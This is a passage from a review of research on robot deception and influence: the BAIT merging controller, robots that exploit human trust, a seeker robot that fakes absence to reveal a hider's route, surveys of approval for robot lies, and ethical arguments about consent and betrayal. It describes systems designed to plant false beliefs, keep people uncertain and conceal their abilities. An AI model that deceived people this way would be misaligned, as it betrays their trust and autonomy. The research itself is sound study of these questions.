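The main statistical tests treat 600 encounters as independent, although only 20 people produced them, so the results look more certain than they are.

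### The BAIT controller

People tend to trust a robot less when they cannot predict what it will do. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, describe a controller that balances unpredictability against trust. Their car must repeatedly merge into a human driver's lane, starting ahead of the driver. The merge succeeds if the driver yields and fails if the driver keeps going or speeds up.

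BAIT keeps the two hidden quantities but narrows φ to a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the driver expects the car to give way. This belief changes slowly over many encounters. The strategy *z* changes quickly and describes how much the driver cares at that moment about making progress and about avoiding a collision. Drivers put progress first if they expect the car to give way and safety first if they expect it to push in. Because φ affects the driver's actions only through *z*, the car cannot observe its effect directly.

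The car estimates both quantities with a particle filter, which keeps a set of guesses and gives more weight to those that fit the evidence. BAIT's filter has two layers, with 20 guesses at φ and 50 guesses at *z* for each guess at φ. At every time step the filter does three things.

1. It shifts the guesses. Those at φ drift a little, and those at *z* move towards the strategy that a driver with that φ would adopt.
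2. It compares the guesses at *z* with the driver's last five actions. A guess gains weight if a driver with those priorities would probably have acted that way.
3. It reweights the guesses at φ, using both how well their attached guesses at *z* explain the driving and what the car's own movements should have led the driver to expect.

For the last of these, the car keeps a running estimate *b* of the driver's expectation:

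new *b* = 0.75 × old *b* + 0.25 × *y*,

where *y* is near 1 if the car's latest movements suggest that it will give way and near 0 if they suggest that it will push in. If *b* starts at 0.8 and the car pushes in, *b* falls to 0.6, then 0.45, then 0.34. The filter uses this evidence only when the car is ahead and within 25 metres of the driver, so that ordinary driving does not count as a negotiation.

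The filter thus combines prediction with feedback from the driver's actions, as Brooks and Szafir recommended.

### Influence, trust and the safety limit

To choose a movement, the planner generates 100 candidate sequences, each five steps long. For each one it predicts how the driver will respond and what they will then believe, and it scores that belief by

belief cost = β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost.

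When β is 1, only influence counts, and when β is 0, only trust does. The two costs are

influence cost = *w*<sub>e</sub>(1 − H)² + *w*<sub>d</sub>φ²

trust cost = *w*<sub>e</sub>H² + *w*<sub>d</sub>(1 − φ)².

H, the entropy of the driver's belief, is 1 when φ is one half and 0 when φ is 0 or 1. The weight on uncertainty, *w*<sub>e</sub>, is much larger than the weight on the direction of the belief, *w*<sub>d</sub>. The weights that Mun and colleagues used give the following costs:

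| What the driver expects | φ | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car will certainly push in | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Either is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| The car will certainly give way | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

A car set to maximise influence therefore does best when the driver is unsure whether it will push in. Its cost is lowest when φ is about one third, meaning that the driver leans slightly towards expecting it to push in. Its cost is nearly as high when the driver is sure that it will push in as when the driver is sure that it will give way.

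A safety limit takes priority over both aims. The planner estimates the task cost of each candidate sequence, which covers collisions and failed merges. If the average plus one standard deviation exceeds a fixed limit, the planner adds a penalty of a billion, so the car effectively never chooses that sequence.

Mun and colleagues tested three versions. The trust version keeps β at 0, and the influence version keeps it at 1. The switching version adjusts β between merges, setting it to 1 if fewer than 60% of its last five merges succeeded or if its estimate of φ is above 0.7, and to 0 otherwise.

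### Does uncertainty make people yield?

Mun and colleagues first ran the three versions against simulated drivers, with 30 runs of 20 merges each. A driver who yields gets less far along the lane, so low progress means the car had influence. The drivers' total progress averaged about 1,958 on the simulator's scale with the trust version and 1,534 with the influence version, which is 22% lower. The average for the switching version was in between.

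Mun and colleagues then tried a car that was assertive but predictable. Its planner favoured making drivers certain that the car would push in. Drivers made about 1,963 units of progress, almost the same as with the trust version. They conclude that influence depends on how predictable the car is, not on what drivers expect it to do.

But they had built something close to this conclusion into the simulated drivers. These drivers became cautious when they were very uncertain, and aggressive when their uncertainty stayed low for six time steps, whatever they expected the car to do. So a simulated driver who was sure that the car would push in became aggressive, while a real one might brake. The rules draw on the earlier finding that people work around a predictable car, including one that keeps merging in front of them. But the people in that earlier work were on a highway and could change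 lanes and pass, while a driver facing a merge has fewer ways to avoid the car.

### Thirty drivers

Thirty people then drove in the simulator, with 20 merges against each version in a balanced order. They rated each version on seven-point scales.

| Median rating | Trust version | Switching version | Influence version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the car to behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Felt comfortable | 5 | 4 | 2 |
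| Felt tense or uneasy | 3 | 5 | 5 |

People made the most progress against the trust version, and their progress grew as they learned that it would give way. They made significantly less progress against the switching version, which held them back about as well as the influence version did. They trusted the switching version significantly more than the influence version. However, they found it harder to anticipate than the trust version, with a median of 4 compared with 6.

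Switching therefore recovered some trust without clearly reducing the car's influence. People still didn't find the car trustworthy, since the median trust rating of 3 is below the middle of the scale, and they were as uneasy with it as with the influence version. Each rating comes from a single question that Mun and colleagues wrote for the study, so small differences should be interpreted cautiously.

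It is also unclear whether people trusted the car because it was predictable. The trust version was accommodating as well, and people may simply have liked being let through. Mun and colleagues tested the assertive but predictable car only in simulation. Testing it with people would have helped to separate these explanations and shown whether real drivers exploit such a car as the simulated ones did.

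They also installed the switching version in a small electric vehicle, which merged in front of a human-driven vehicle. The driver yielded consistently over ten merges. This shows that the controller runs fast enough on a real vehicle, but the test didn't compare it with another controller, and we can infer little about other people from one driver.

### Checking a belief that nobody can see

In the simulations, Mun and colleagues could compare the filter's estimates with the beliefs they had programmed. They had no such record for real drivers, so they later used the recordings to work out which beliefs and strategies best explained each person's driving, and scored the filter against those.

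The filter's estimates of φ were close to the reconstruction's, with a mean squared error between 0.02 and 0.05. But the reconstruction made the same assumptions as the filter about how belief shapes strategy, and it penalised beliefs far from the running estimate *b*, which the filter also uses. The two were therefore bound to agree to some extent, and both could be wrong about what the driver was thinking.

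Brooks and Szafir avoided this problem by telling participants in advance what their robot would do. That would defeat the purpose of a study on changing beliefs, but an experimenter could pause between merges and ask drivers how likely the car is to give way next time. People's stated views of a robot do not always match how they play against it, but their answers would at least be independent of the filter.

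### Is keeping someone uncertain deception?

Deception, in the sense used here, requires that the person infer something false and that the robot gain an advantage. A person can be uncertain without being mistaken. If a drone holds its course in half of its encounters, someone who gives it an even chance of doing so is right. They are in the same position as a player whose opponent uses the decoy half the time. The robot gains because the person lacks information, even though the person believes nothing false.

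The case is different when people are uncertain about the robot's aims. In the 2022 paper, Sagheb and colleagues propose rewarding a robot for leaving people unsure whether it is trying to avoid collisions. The robot is in fact trying to, because its reward function penalises collisions. If someone who had worked this out came to think it was only as likely as not, their belief would be less accurate and the robot would benefit. Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that robots "may *mislead* humans" in this way. This also meets Alon and colleagues' definition of a deceptive policy, which only requires the victim to find a false type as likely as the true one.

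BAIT is harder to classify. Its φ concerns what the car will do, and a car that sometimes pushes in and sometimes gives way can leave drivers with accurate expectations. But the safety limit should stop the car from pushing in when it predicts a serious crash risk. A driver who knew this could presumably make the car give way at every merge by holding their speed, so the car's influence depends partly on drivers not knowing how cautious it is.

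The directional part of the influence cost favours drivers who think the car has only about a one-in-three chance of giving way. These drivers are wrong if the car gives way more often than that. To find out, experimenters would need to compare drivers' expectations with how often the car actually gives way.

### Exploiting trust

In earlier research on influence, robots did plant false beliefs. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, studied people who do not know a robot's objective and infer it from the robot's actions. In their model, a trusting person takes those actions at face value, assuming that the robot acts as it would if the person knew its objective. A fully rational person realises that the robot may be choosing its actions to influence what they infer.

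In their example, a robot and a human set a table in two steps. Either can bring up to two plates per step, but they cannot both carry plates in the same step. Each scores a point for every plate on the table at the end. For carrying *u* plates in one step, the robot loses 0.2*u*² points and the human loses 0.25*u*².

If the human knows the robot's costs, the robot brings two plates at both steps. It scores 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4, and the human, who brings none, scores 4. If the human is trusting, the robot brings one plate and stops. The human concludes that carrying must be hard for the robot and brings two more, for a total of three plates instead of four. The robot now scores 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, and the human scores 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2.

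Being rational protects the human only if they already have some idea of how hard carrying is for the robot. If they think carrying is probably easy for it, seeing it bring a single plate does not convince them otherwise, and the robot has to bring all four. If they consider a wide range of difficulty levels equally likely, the trick works on them too.

Losey and Sadigh also had ten people help a virtual robot balance a pendulum on a cart. In five trials the robot helped throughout, and in another five it began by tipping the pendulum off balance so that people would take over. Keeping the pendulum upright was one of the robot's goals in both cases, but people's average agreement that this was its goal was 5.60 out of 7 for the helpful robot and 3.45 for the other. They felt they understood the two robots about equally well, so many were wrong without knowing it.

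People did more of the balancing with the misleading robot, though the pendulum spent less time upright. Losey and Sadigh suggest that misleading patients in this way could benefit them in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much keeps them from doing enough themselves.

Five trials are too few to show whether the trick stops working with repetition. The driving studies suggest that it might, so later models represent the person as adapting rather than permanently trusting. Losey is also an author of the 2022 and 2025 papers and the BAIT paper, so most of the evidence here about fading and lasting influence comes from one group of collaborators.

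### Making a person reveal a plan

A robot can also gain by making a person's goals easier to infer. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for a robot to steer people towards "critical decision points". At these points, people with different goals would make different moves, so the next move reveals the goal. The method is used in both a cooperative cooking task and a competitive game of hide-and-seek. The robot is the seeker in that game, whereas it hid in Wagner and Arkin's experiments.

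For each possible goal *g*, the robot has a set of plausible ways to pursue it, which together give a probability π<sub>g</sub> for each next move. The robot scores a situation *s* by how much these predictions disagree:

M(*s*) = the sum of D(π<sub>g</sub>, π<sub>g′</sub>) over all pairs of goals.

D measures the difference between two predictions. Suppose it is 1 when they name different moves and 0 when they name the same one. At a crossroads where four goals call for four different directions, all six pairs of predictions disagree, so M is 6. In a corridor where every goal calls for continuing ahead, M is 0. A situation is a critical decision point if M exceeds a chosen threshold.

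In the hidden-object game, showing an object creates such a point because trusting and suspicious players respond to it differently. Hiding both objects does not, since both kinds of player then have to guess. A robot that expects to play the same person again therefore has a reason to show an object in the first game, even at some risk of losing.

The hide-and-seek players are two small wheeled robots with forward-facing cameras. The hider takes one of several routes to a hiding place. The seeker knows the routes but not which one the hider has chosen. If the hider sees the seeker, it evades it and later returns to its route. A seeker that simply gives chase therefore learns little about which route the hider chose, because it keeps seeing the hider flee.

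Ghose and colleagues program the seeker to show itself so that the hider flees towards a critical decision point. The seeker then leaves the hider's field of view and watches which way it turns when it resumes its route. To plan this, it looks five moves ahead and gives each possible future the cost

(λ<sub>1</sub> × distance to the hider + λ<sub>2</sub> × the hider's distance from the nearest critical decision point) / *b*(*g*),

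where *b*(*g*) is the probability that the hider is following the route assumed in that future. Dividing by it makes futures based on unlikely routes more expensive. The seeker updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever it sees the hider move.

The seeker's disappearing act probably counts as deception when the hider is a person. Someone who returns to their route because they can no longer see the seeker presumably thinks that nobody is watching, and this false belief helps the seeker.

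Ghose and colleagues ran 20 simulated games on each of four maps: three rooms of different sizes and a crossroads with four hallways. Each map had six to eight possible routes, and a game ended after 100 time steps if the seeker had not caught the hider. They compared their seeker with two others that also used Bayes' rule to infer the route. One explored at random, and the other approached the hider whenever it was visible. On every map, their seeker caught the hider soonest on average.

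They then tested the method on physical robots in a laboratory, with five trials for each of six routes. On average, their seeker caught the hider in 27 time steps, compared with about 66 for the random explorer and 51 for the pursuer. The method therefore still works when the seeker relies on a real camera and a map built from sensor data.

A researcher controlled the hider and followed one of the routes on the seeker's list, so the trials do not show how well the method would work against an independent player. The seeker assumes that the hider's goal stays fixed and that the hider makes no mistakes, but a person might change destination after being spotted. A person who realised what the seeker was doing could also deliberately turn the wrong way at a critical decision point. The seeker does not model what the hider believes about it, so it would treat the false turn as evidence of the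 hider's real route.

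## Surveys: which robot deceptions people accept

The experiments described so far measured what people do when a robot misleads or influences them, but few asked whether people think a robot should do so. Researchers usually study that question with vignettes, short written stories that people read and judge. Most of these stories involve a robot that misleads a customer, a patient or a colleague. None involves a robot that bluffs an opponent to win, so they provide only indirect evidence about the hidden-object game.

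### Do people think a robot can lie?

People who think of a robot as a mere machine might regard its false statements as errors rather than lies. *Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021) tested this with a story set in a hotel. A guest asks the receptionist, Ken, to let him speak to the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and does not want to be disturbed, so he says she is not in the hotel. Ken was an experienced employee in some versions and an advanced robot that makes its own decisions in others. Kneer also varied whether the statement was false or happened to be true because the manager had just gone out without Ken's knowledge.

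Kneer recruited 399 people in the United States and analysed the answers of 333, each of whom had read one of the four versions.

| Share who thought that Ken | Human, false statement | Robot, false statement | Human, true statement | Robot, true statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| intended to deceive the guest | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |
| actually deceived the guest | 98% | 97% | 16% | 18% |

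We calculated the second and third rows from Kneer's regression results.

When the statement was false, people judged the robot and the human almost identically. When it was accidentally true, they were significantly less likely to think the robot intended to deceive, though more than three quarters still did. Most people also thought Ken had lied even when the guest ended up with a true belief. They seem to care about what the speaker was trying to do. Under the definition of deception used here, a decoy that fools nobody is likewise an attempt to deceive.

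The story made it easy to see the robot as having a mind by stating that Ken "knows" and "thinks" certain things. Readers only had to infer the intention. They also had to answer yes or no, so they could not say that the robot lied only in a figurative sense. Kneer cites earlier research in which most people, given the option, declined to call an artificial agent's knowledge merely metaphorical, but that research did not cover intentions.

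It is also unclear whether people would judge a deceptive movement as they judge a spoken lie. A receptionist who says something false is lying in a familiar way, but a robot that holds up a football has not asserted anything. When Gray and Breazeal revealed the hidden cylinder, some viewers described the robot's actions without mentioning any motive.

### What people approve of

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), Rosero, Dula and colleagues asked 498 people to each judge one of three stories, each written to represent one of Danaher's kinds of deception.

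In the story about external state deception, a robot looks after Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease. She asks when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago, but the robot tells her he will be back soon. In the hidden state story, a cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly films a guest called Alex. In the superficial state story, a robot that cannot feel anything complains of soreness while helping a shop worker called Anita carry a couch. Anita tells it to stop and asks another colleague to help instead.

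| Kind of deception | Average approval (−100 to 100) | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Called the behaviour deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| External state (the lie to Maria) | 22.7 | 62.4 | 93 of 169 (55%) |
| Hidden state (the secret filming) | −74.6 | 78.3 | 117 of 161 (73%) |
| Superficial state (the false complaint) | −39.3 | 60.4 | 92 of 166 (55%) |

People found the lie to Maria and the complaint about soreness roughly equally deceptive, but approval ratings for the two differed by 62 points, so perceived deceptiveness alone doesn't explain the ratings. Opinions about the lie to Maria also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points, so many people disapproved of it even though its average rating was positive.

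The ratings partly match Danaher's view. He considers hidden state deception the most serious kind, and people approved of it least. But he thinks superficial state deception is mostly not deception, and only 36 of 166 people said the robot's complaint was not deceptive. Rosero and colleagues had expected more people to be unsure about this story than about the others, since ethicists disagree about such cases, but 38 people were unsure, the same number as for the lie to Maria.

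The researchers also asked, "How would you justify what the robot did?" Of the people who read about Maria, 64 said the lie prevented harm and 34 said it spared her feelings, both reasons that the researchers had identified in pilot tests. Ten said nothing could justify it. For the secret filming, 38 people gave one of the expected reasons, either security or checking the quality of the cleaning, but 58 refused to justify it. For the false complaint, 44 people said the robot was trying to bond with its colleagues, one mentioned research, and 38 refused to justify it.

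The question prompts people to think of an excuse even if they don't accept it, so the refusals are probably more informative than the justifications. Some people may also have been judging a different behaviour from the one the story was meant to illustrate. When the researchers asked which behaviour they had in mind, only about two thirds explicitly named the intended one.

A larger problem is that each kind of deception appeared in only one story, as Rosero and colleagues acknowledge. The lie to Maria is meant to spare her pain, while the filming invades Alex's privacy for someone else's purposes and the complaint leaves another worker to carry the couch. People may have been responding to who gained and who lost, so the same kind of deception might be rated very differently in another story. The decoy in the hidden-object game is mainly external state deception, like the lie to Maria,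 but it is meant to make the person lose, so we can't infer from people's approval of a kind lie to a patient that they would approve of the decoy.

### Lying for the good of a team

In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) asked when one member of a rescue team may mislead another. They recruited 147 people online and showed them the plan of an earthquake-damaged building that two teammates were searching for victims. Of the participants, 49 judged a human who misled a human, 50 judged a robot that misled a human, and 48 judged a human who misled a robot. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with statements about three situations.

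- **A false report.** One teammate tells the other that an area has already been searched, so that the other will go elsewhere and the two need not negotiate.
- **A simpler explanation.** One teammate is taking a roundabout route because rubble blocks several passages. Asked to explain it, they falsely say that a particular door is blocked, which is quicker than listing all the rubble.
- **A blocked path.** One teammate needs to get through a locked door and has no key. They block the other's path, so that the other has to unlock the door and take a longer route.

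People were divided over the false report, and few gave neutral answers. Who was misleading whom made no significant difference. People were more willing to accept the false explanation, especially when the listener was a robot (about 60% in favour). They were ambivalent about a human blocking another human's path, more supportive when a robot did it, and most supportive when a human blocked a robot's path (again about 60%).

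Across all the questions, people judged a robot that misled a human almost exactly as they judged a human who did so. This fits Kneer's finding that people apply much the same concept of lying to robots and humans. But with around 50 people in each group, Chakraborti and Kambhampati could easily have missed a difference of 10 or 15 percentage points on any one question. Support for the deception was about 10 points higher when the robot was the one misled.

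They then asked whether people would still agree if the teammate would probably find out when the team watched a replay. Support for the false explanation and the blocked path fell, though people remained fairly positive about misleading a robot. Opinions of the false report hardly changed. The replay may have made people think about how the teammate would feel, or they may have just wanted to avoid an awkward conversation.

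People objected much less when the speaker explained the roundabout route with a true fact instead of a false obstacle. The speaker says that the two halves of the building are not connected in the upper part of the map, which is true but was not used to choose the route. Only 15% of people opposed this explanation when one human gave it to another, and support was higher still when a robot gave or received it. People therefore seem to care more about whether an explanation is true than about whether it accurately describes how the robot reached its decision.

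Of these cases, the false report is closest to the decoy, because it plants a false belief to change where someone goes. Blocking the path influences the teammate without creating a false belief about the route. The teammate sees correctly that the way is blocked and responds sensibly, but may not realise that the obstruction was deliberate. The survey still asked people whether it was fine to provide "this untrue information" in that case, so it is hard to know what they were agreeing to.

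The statements also said that the deception would work. For example, people had to say whether the false report was fine "since it achieves greater teaming performance". A real robot could be wrong about that, and a false report that an area was clear might then leave a victim undiscovered. *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) describes the same survey and adds that the teammate could have sent the correct information instead of the lie, whose only advantage was being shorter.

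People may be less tolerant of deception when the stakes are higher. For *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Cruz, Chen and colleagues ran three online surveys in early 2023 and kept 246 responses. The stories were about teaching an older adult to sort pills, teaching a child to swim, and playing the board game Connect 4 with either. The first survey described a human teacher or player. The second described a robot instead, and the third also described a robot but included videos of most of the scenes. Cruz and colleagues report that both the level of risk and the age of the person deceived affected whether people found deception acceptable.

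### Whom people blame

Kneer also asked how much blame Ken deserved, on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot received about as much blame as the human, and both received less when the statement turned out to be true.

These findings don't show that people would blame a robot instead of its makers. Kneer's story mentions no programmer, and the only question about blame concerned Ken. Rosero and colleagues asked whether anyone else in their stories had behaved deceptively. Of the 161 people who read about the secret filming, only 32 said that nobody else had, while 111 named the owner or manager of the house and 16 named the robot's creator. But 132 of the 169 people who read about Maria, and 123 of the 166 who read about the complaint, named nobody else. People seem more likely to call someone besides the robot deceptive when the story includes an obvious person who might want the deception.

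Esposito, Rossi and Rossi (2025) argue in *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a systematic review of research on human-robot interaction, that a robot can only be an instrument of deception and that its developers bear all the responsibility. Kneer worries that if people blame the robot, a company that uses a lying robot for marketing, for example, might escape some of the blame it deserves.

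### Reading about a deception and falling for one

Vignettes can measure what people think a robot should do, but not how they will react after it has fooled them. Readers know the truth from the beginning, and the writer has already chosen which facts matter. Participants in Rosero and colleagues' survey learn that Alex does not know about the camera, so they can disapprove on his behalf, but they never feel safe in the house and then discover that they were wrong.

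For this reason, Esposito and colleagues left such studies out of their review. They included only experiments in which researchers deliberately programmed a robot to deceive people and measured those same people's reactions. They searched two scientific databases in early 2024 and found 16 qualifying studies. They may have missed relevant experiments on cheating or influence, because their search required the word "deception" and they kept only papers that explicitly described the robot's behaviour as deceptive.

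Across the 16 studies, the effects ranged from a loss of trust to greater engagement and better performance. *RoboLeaks*, a related paper by Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, summarises findings from games and deceptive movement. People often find a deceptive robot more entertaining and credit it with strategic skill or a desire to win. They may be unable to tell honest from deceptive behaviour at the start of a game, but they grow more suspicious as it goes on. A robot that swerves obviously towards the wrong target fools people only until they adapt, while subtler or changing movements can keep them uncertain for longer. These findings agree with the experiments described earlier, including those in which drivers learned to work around a predictable car.

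The results for trust and performance conflict more, perhaps partly because a deception can help until people discover it and do harm afterward. Cruz and colleagues describe a rehabilitation system that understated how much effort patients were making, which led them to try harder and recover better. They also describe an adviser that helped human teams by exaggerating its confidence. In both cases, people did not know the system was misleading them. Cruz and colleagues also cite seven studies in which people thought worse of a robot after learning that it had deceived them, and one in which learning this made no difference.

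Gray and Breazeal's decoy is a partial exception, since many more people wanted the robot on their team once they saw the trick. A vignette study could not have measured that change, because its readers would have known about the hidden cylinder from the start. But the result does not show that the surveys measure approval inaccurately, because people can enjoy a robot's trick and still think it less ethical, as they did with the Turkish ice cream robot.

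People's own encounters with a robot can also affect whether they call it deceptive. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, a field study with older adults, only 21% of the participants interviewed thought a robot that displayed emotions was emotionally deceptive, compared with the 55% of Rosero and colleagues' readers who said this of the robot that complained of soreness. The figures are not directly comparable, because the field researchers deliberately kept the emotional displays mild and their robot did not use them to get out of work. But everyone in the field study who found the robot deceptive had a medium or high score for attachment to it, and people who read only a few paragraphs about a fictional robot have no chance to become attached.

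### Agreeing to a game

None of these surveys varied whether the deceived person had agreed to a game that allows bluffing, which may make a large difference to what people approve of. The hotel guest, Maria, Alex and Anita have not agreed to let anyone mislead them, and the rescue workers presumably expect honest reports from each other.

The Connect 4 stories come closest to the decoy, since the person has at least agreed to play. But in these stories the robot deceives the person by losing on purpose, disguising weak moves as mistakes or letting the other player cheat, so that a frustrated learner will keep playing. Someone who agrees to play Connect 4 accepts that the opponent will try to win, and may be annoyed to discover that it did not. The robot also gains no advantage over the learner, so these stories do not test the kind of deception the decoy involves.

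Cruz and colleagues examined the effects of risk, age, frustration and ability on people's judgments of robot deception. Both low-risk stories involved a game, but neither high-risk story did. They point out that the word "game" alone could explain why people judged the stories differently. If so, the effect might come from the players' consent or from a feeling that games don't matter much.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati raise the question of consent but do not test it. They doubt that anyone can yet say what a user agreement for a deceptive machine would look like, or whether people can consent to deception at all.

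A vignette would be a good way to test whether consent matters. The same robot could use the same decoy against two people, only one of whom had agreed to rules that allowed bluffing. In a live game, telling players that bluffing was allowed would also make them more suspicious, so fewer would fall for the decoy. In a vignette, researchers can specify that both people fell for it.

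## Ethical arguments: when shaping a belief wrongs the person

Deception normally wrongs people because it makes them act on a false belief without their agreement. The best argument for letting a robot use a decoy is that people who join a bluffing game, such as poker, have agreed to the risk of being deceived. They know that the other players will try to mislead them, and they may bluff in return. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) quotes a line saying that consent "transforms the brawl into the boxing match".

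A person who agrees to play a bluffing game consents only to the deceptions that belong to the game, just as a boxer agrees to be punched, but not by an opponent with a horseshoe in his glove.

### Deception inside and outside the rules

Pfleegor and Rosenberg, who write on the philosophy of sport, start from a distinction that Kathleen Pearson drew in 1973. Strategic deception is part of playing, as when a footballer leans left and then runs right. Definitional deception breaks the agreement to play, because someone agrees to one activity and then secretly does another, as when a boxer agrees to box and then fights with a loaded glove.

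The decoy is a strategic move within the rules of the hidden-object game, which let the robot carry both objects and hide either of them. The person knows that only one player can win, and part of their task is to work out what the robot has really played.

Nico, a robot that played rock-paper-scissors, changed its hand after seeing its opponent's. This broke the agreement to play, but Nico did it in plain sight, so it wronged the player by breaking a rule, not by creating a false belief. The robot that moved its ship in Battleship and declared a miss broke a rule and also created a false belief, so its action is a clear case of definitional deception.

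Suppose that before the hidden-object game begins, the person asks whether the robot can see over the dividers. The robot says no, but it is receiving pictures from a ceiling camera. The person agrees to play, believing that both sides will have to guess, when only the person will. This is definitional deception too, even if the robot follows every rule once play has started. It is also a lie, unlike holding up a football, which asserts nothing. Alexander and Sherwin (2003) note that the prevailing moral theories strongly condemn false assertion in particular.

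Some games allow lying, as when poker players lie about their cards. If the robot says "I'm playing the football" as it crosses the room, the person can treat that as another bluff. The answer about the camera is different because the person relies on it to decide what game they are joining. A robot that can bluff in words therefore needs a clear signal for when the bluffing starts and stops.

Pfleegor and Rosenberg think Pearson's two categories leave out some features of deception in sport. A robot that loses on purpose to encourage a learner, as in the Connect 4 stories described earlier, is a difficult case. Losing this way breaks no rule and is meant kindly, but the learner has agreed to a contest that is not taking place. If that makes the deception definitional, the learner's agreement to play does not cover it, even though it would cover a ruthless bluff.

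Pfleegor and Rosenberg also require the deceiver to have intended the deception, but a robot may be unable to intend anything. *Functional analysis of human deception* argues instead that behaviour is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead, since plants and animals deceive and most of them cannot form intentions. On that account the decoy is deceptive, because Gray and Breazeal gave the robot the goal of showing the football and concealing the cylinder.

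### What a player agrees to when the opponent is a machine

Card players know roughly what their human opponents can do, but someone playing against a robot may not know that it models their beliefs, how well it does so, or what information it keeps about them after the game.

Thellman and colleagues' results suggest that most newcomers probably do not expect a robot to think about their thoughts. They may accept bluffing in general but assume that this opponent cannot bluff. A defender of the decoy can reply that players have no duty to reveal their skill, and that a good poker player need not correct an opponent who takes them for a beginner. That seems fair when little is at stake, but many people would call it hustling when the game is played for money.

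The reply also assumes that the hidden skill is a familiar one. Berzuk and colleagues imagine a sales robot that reads a customer's face and body with high-speed cameras while searching everything the customer has posted publicly online, and shows no sign of doing either. A robot could use the same methods to estimate how suspicious its opponent is. Gray and Breazeal's robot was less intrusive, because it worked out what the person could see, which an attentive human opponent could also do.

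Human opponents also remember past games, but a robot can pass its memories to other robots, and its owner can sell them. A record of how readily someone trusts a display and how they react after being fooled would help anyone who wanted to mislead them again. The rules of the game do not cover such a record, and a player who agrees to be fooled during the game has not agreed to become easier to fool afterward.

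Berzuk and colleagues doubt that telling people all this in advance would be a sufficient remedy. They borrow their standard from medicine and research, where informed consent requires people to receive the information, understand it and choose freely. A patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" may not realise that the surgeon is going to take out a whole organ.

Berzuk and colleagues argue that robots make both understanding and free choice harder, because social cues trigger responses that may have biological roots. Infants follow a robot's gaze, and adults see emotion in the movements of a stick. These responses may persist even when people know the truth, just as people become attached to film characters they know to be fictional. The paper also describes an experiment in which a robot asked people to carry on with a menial task. The participants knew that they could stop at any time,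 but when they tried to, the robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed. Some explained that they had not thought a robot could respond to anything unexpected, so remembering that it was a machine was part of why they gave in to the pressure.

This is some evidence that information alone does not protect people. But more than half of the participants did not give in, and those who did may have been obeying the researchers behind the robot. Berzuk and colleagues argue from theory and ran no experiment of their own.

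Their doubt is also weaker for games like the hidden-object game. Far fewer people in the decoy group chose the football after the reveal, so most of them evidently used what they had learned. The students who knew how their opponents in the Mod game reasoned also used that knowledge, at least against the simplest opponent. But these tricks involved objects and numbers. A robot that looked hurt whenever the person reached for the winning object would be appealing to the person's feelings, and the person might hesitate even if they knew why it looked hurt. Consent to a bluffing game is therefore more convincing when the bluff gives the person something to reason about.

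### Concealed abilities and betrayal

A robot that hides how well it can read people commits what Danaher calls hidden state deception, which he considers the gravest kind. His argument relies on a distinction by the philosopher Avishai Margalit. A thin relation, such as a sale between strangers, has a limited purpose and carries few duties. A thick relation, such as friendship or family, rests on shared memories, shared meaning and a sense of belonging, and the people in it owe each other loyalty. To betray someone is to give them good reason to reconsider what the relation meant. Betrayal usually involves a third party, as when a husband has an affair.

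Danaher argues that people can have thick relations with some robots. Companies sell robots as companions and carers, and design them to laugh with their owners and share their lives. A company that encourages this attachment should not escape the duties that come with it by pointing out that the companion is a machine. If the companion secretly records its owner for an advertiser, that is like a friend selling the owner's secrets. Danaher thinks the duty of loyalty is harder to override in a thick relation than in a thin one, where a good enough purpose might easily justify the concealment.

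He recommends asking whose purposes a robot's signals really serve, and names the question after Cyrano de Bergerac. In Edmond Rostand's play, Cyrano writes love letters for a more handsome man to send, and Roxane, who thinks the sender wrote them, falls in love with a man who does not exist.

The hidden-object game is a single meeting between strangers, so there is little relationship to betray. Danaher's argument would apply much more strongly to a robot that had lived with a family for years and used what it knew about them to win their money at cards.

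Margalit himself suggests that only humans can have thick relations. Danaher's reply, which he calls ethical behaviourism, is that we can judge other people's feelings only by how they behave, so if a robot consistently does everything we expect of a friend, we should treat its friendship as real. He adds that anyone who thinks all such friendships are fake will struggle to explain why a robot's betrayal is especially bad. But a sceptic can point out that exploiting someone who wrongly believes they have a friend is cruel, and that the mistake makes them easier to exploit.

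Another objection is that people expect robots to follow looser rules than humans and to give more weight to consequences. Danaher answers that the studies behind this claim used trolley dilemmas, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. People may expect something else of a companion. In any case, people's expectations of a robot do not determine how it ought to treat them.

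Berzuk and colleagues object to Danaher's ranking of the three kinds of deception. Danaher mostly excuses robots that seem to have feelings or abilities they lack, but Berzuk and colleagues reply that overestimating a robot can do harm, because people trust it too much and follow its bad advice. They think false statements about the outside world may also be more serious from a robot than from a person, because people may assume the robot has looked the facts up online. Danaher partly allows for this, since he accepts that a companion that keeps giving bad advice could damage a thick relation too.

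Betrayal also does not fully explain why hiding an ability is wrong. In Rosero and colleagues' survey, the deception people approved of least was a cleaning robot secretly filming a guest, who had almost no relationship with it. The guest had a claim to privacy regardless. Danaher can agree, because he considers any use of a signal to conceal a capacity morally concerning, and thinks betrayal makes it worse. For an opponent in a game, it is more useful to ask whether they would still have agreed to play if they had known what the robot could do.

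### Deceiving people for their own good

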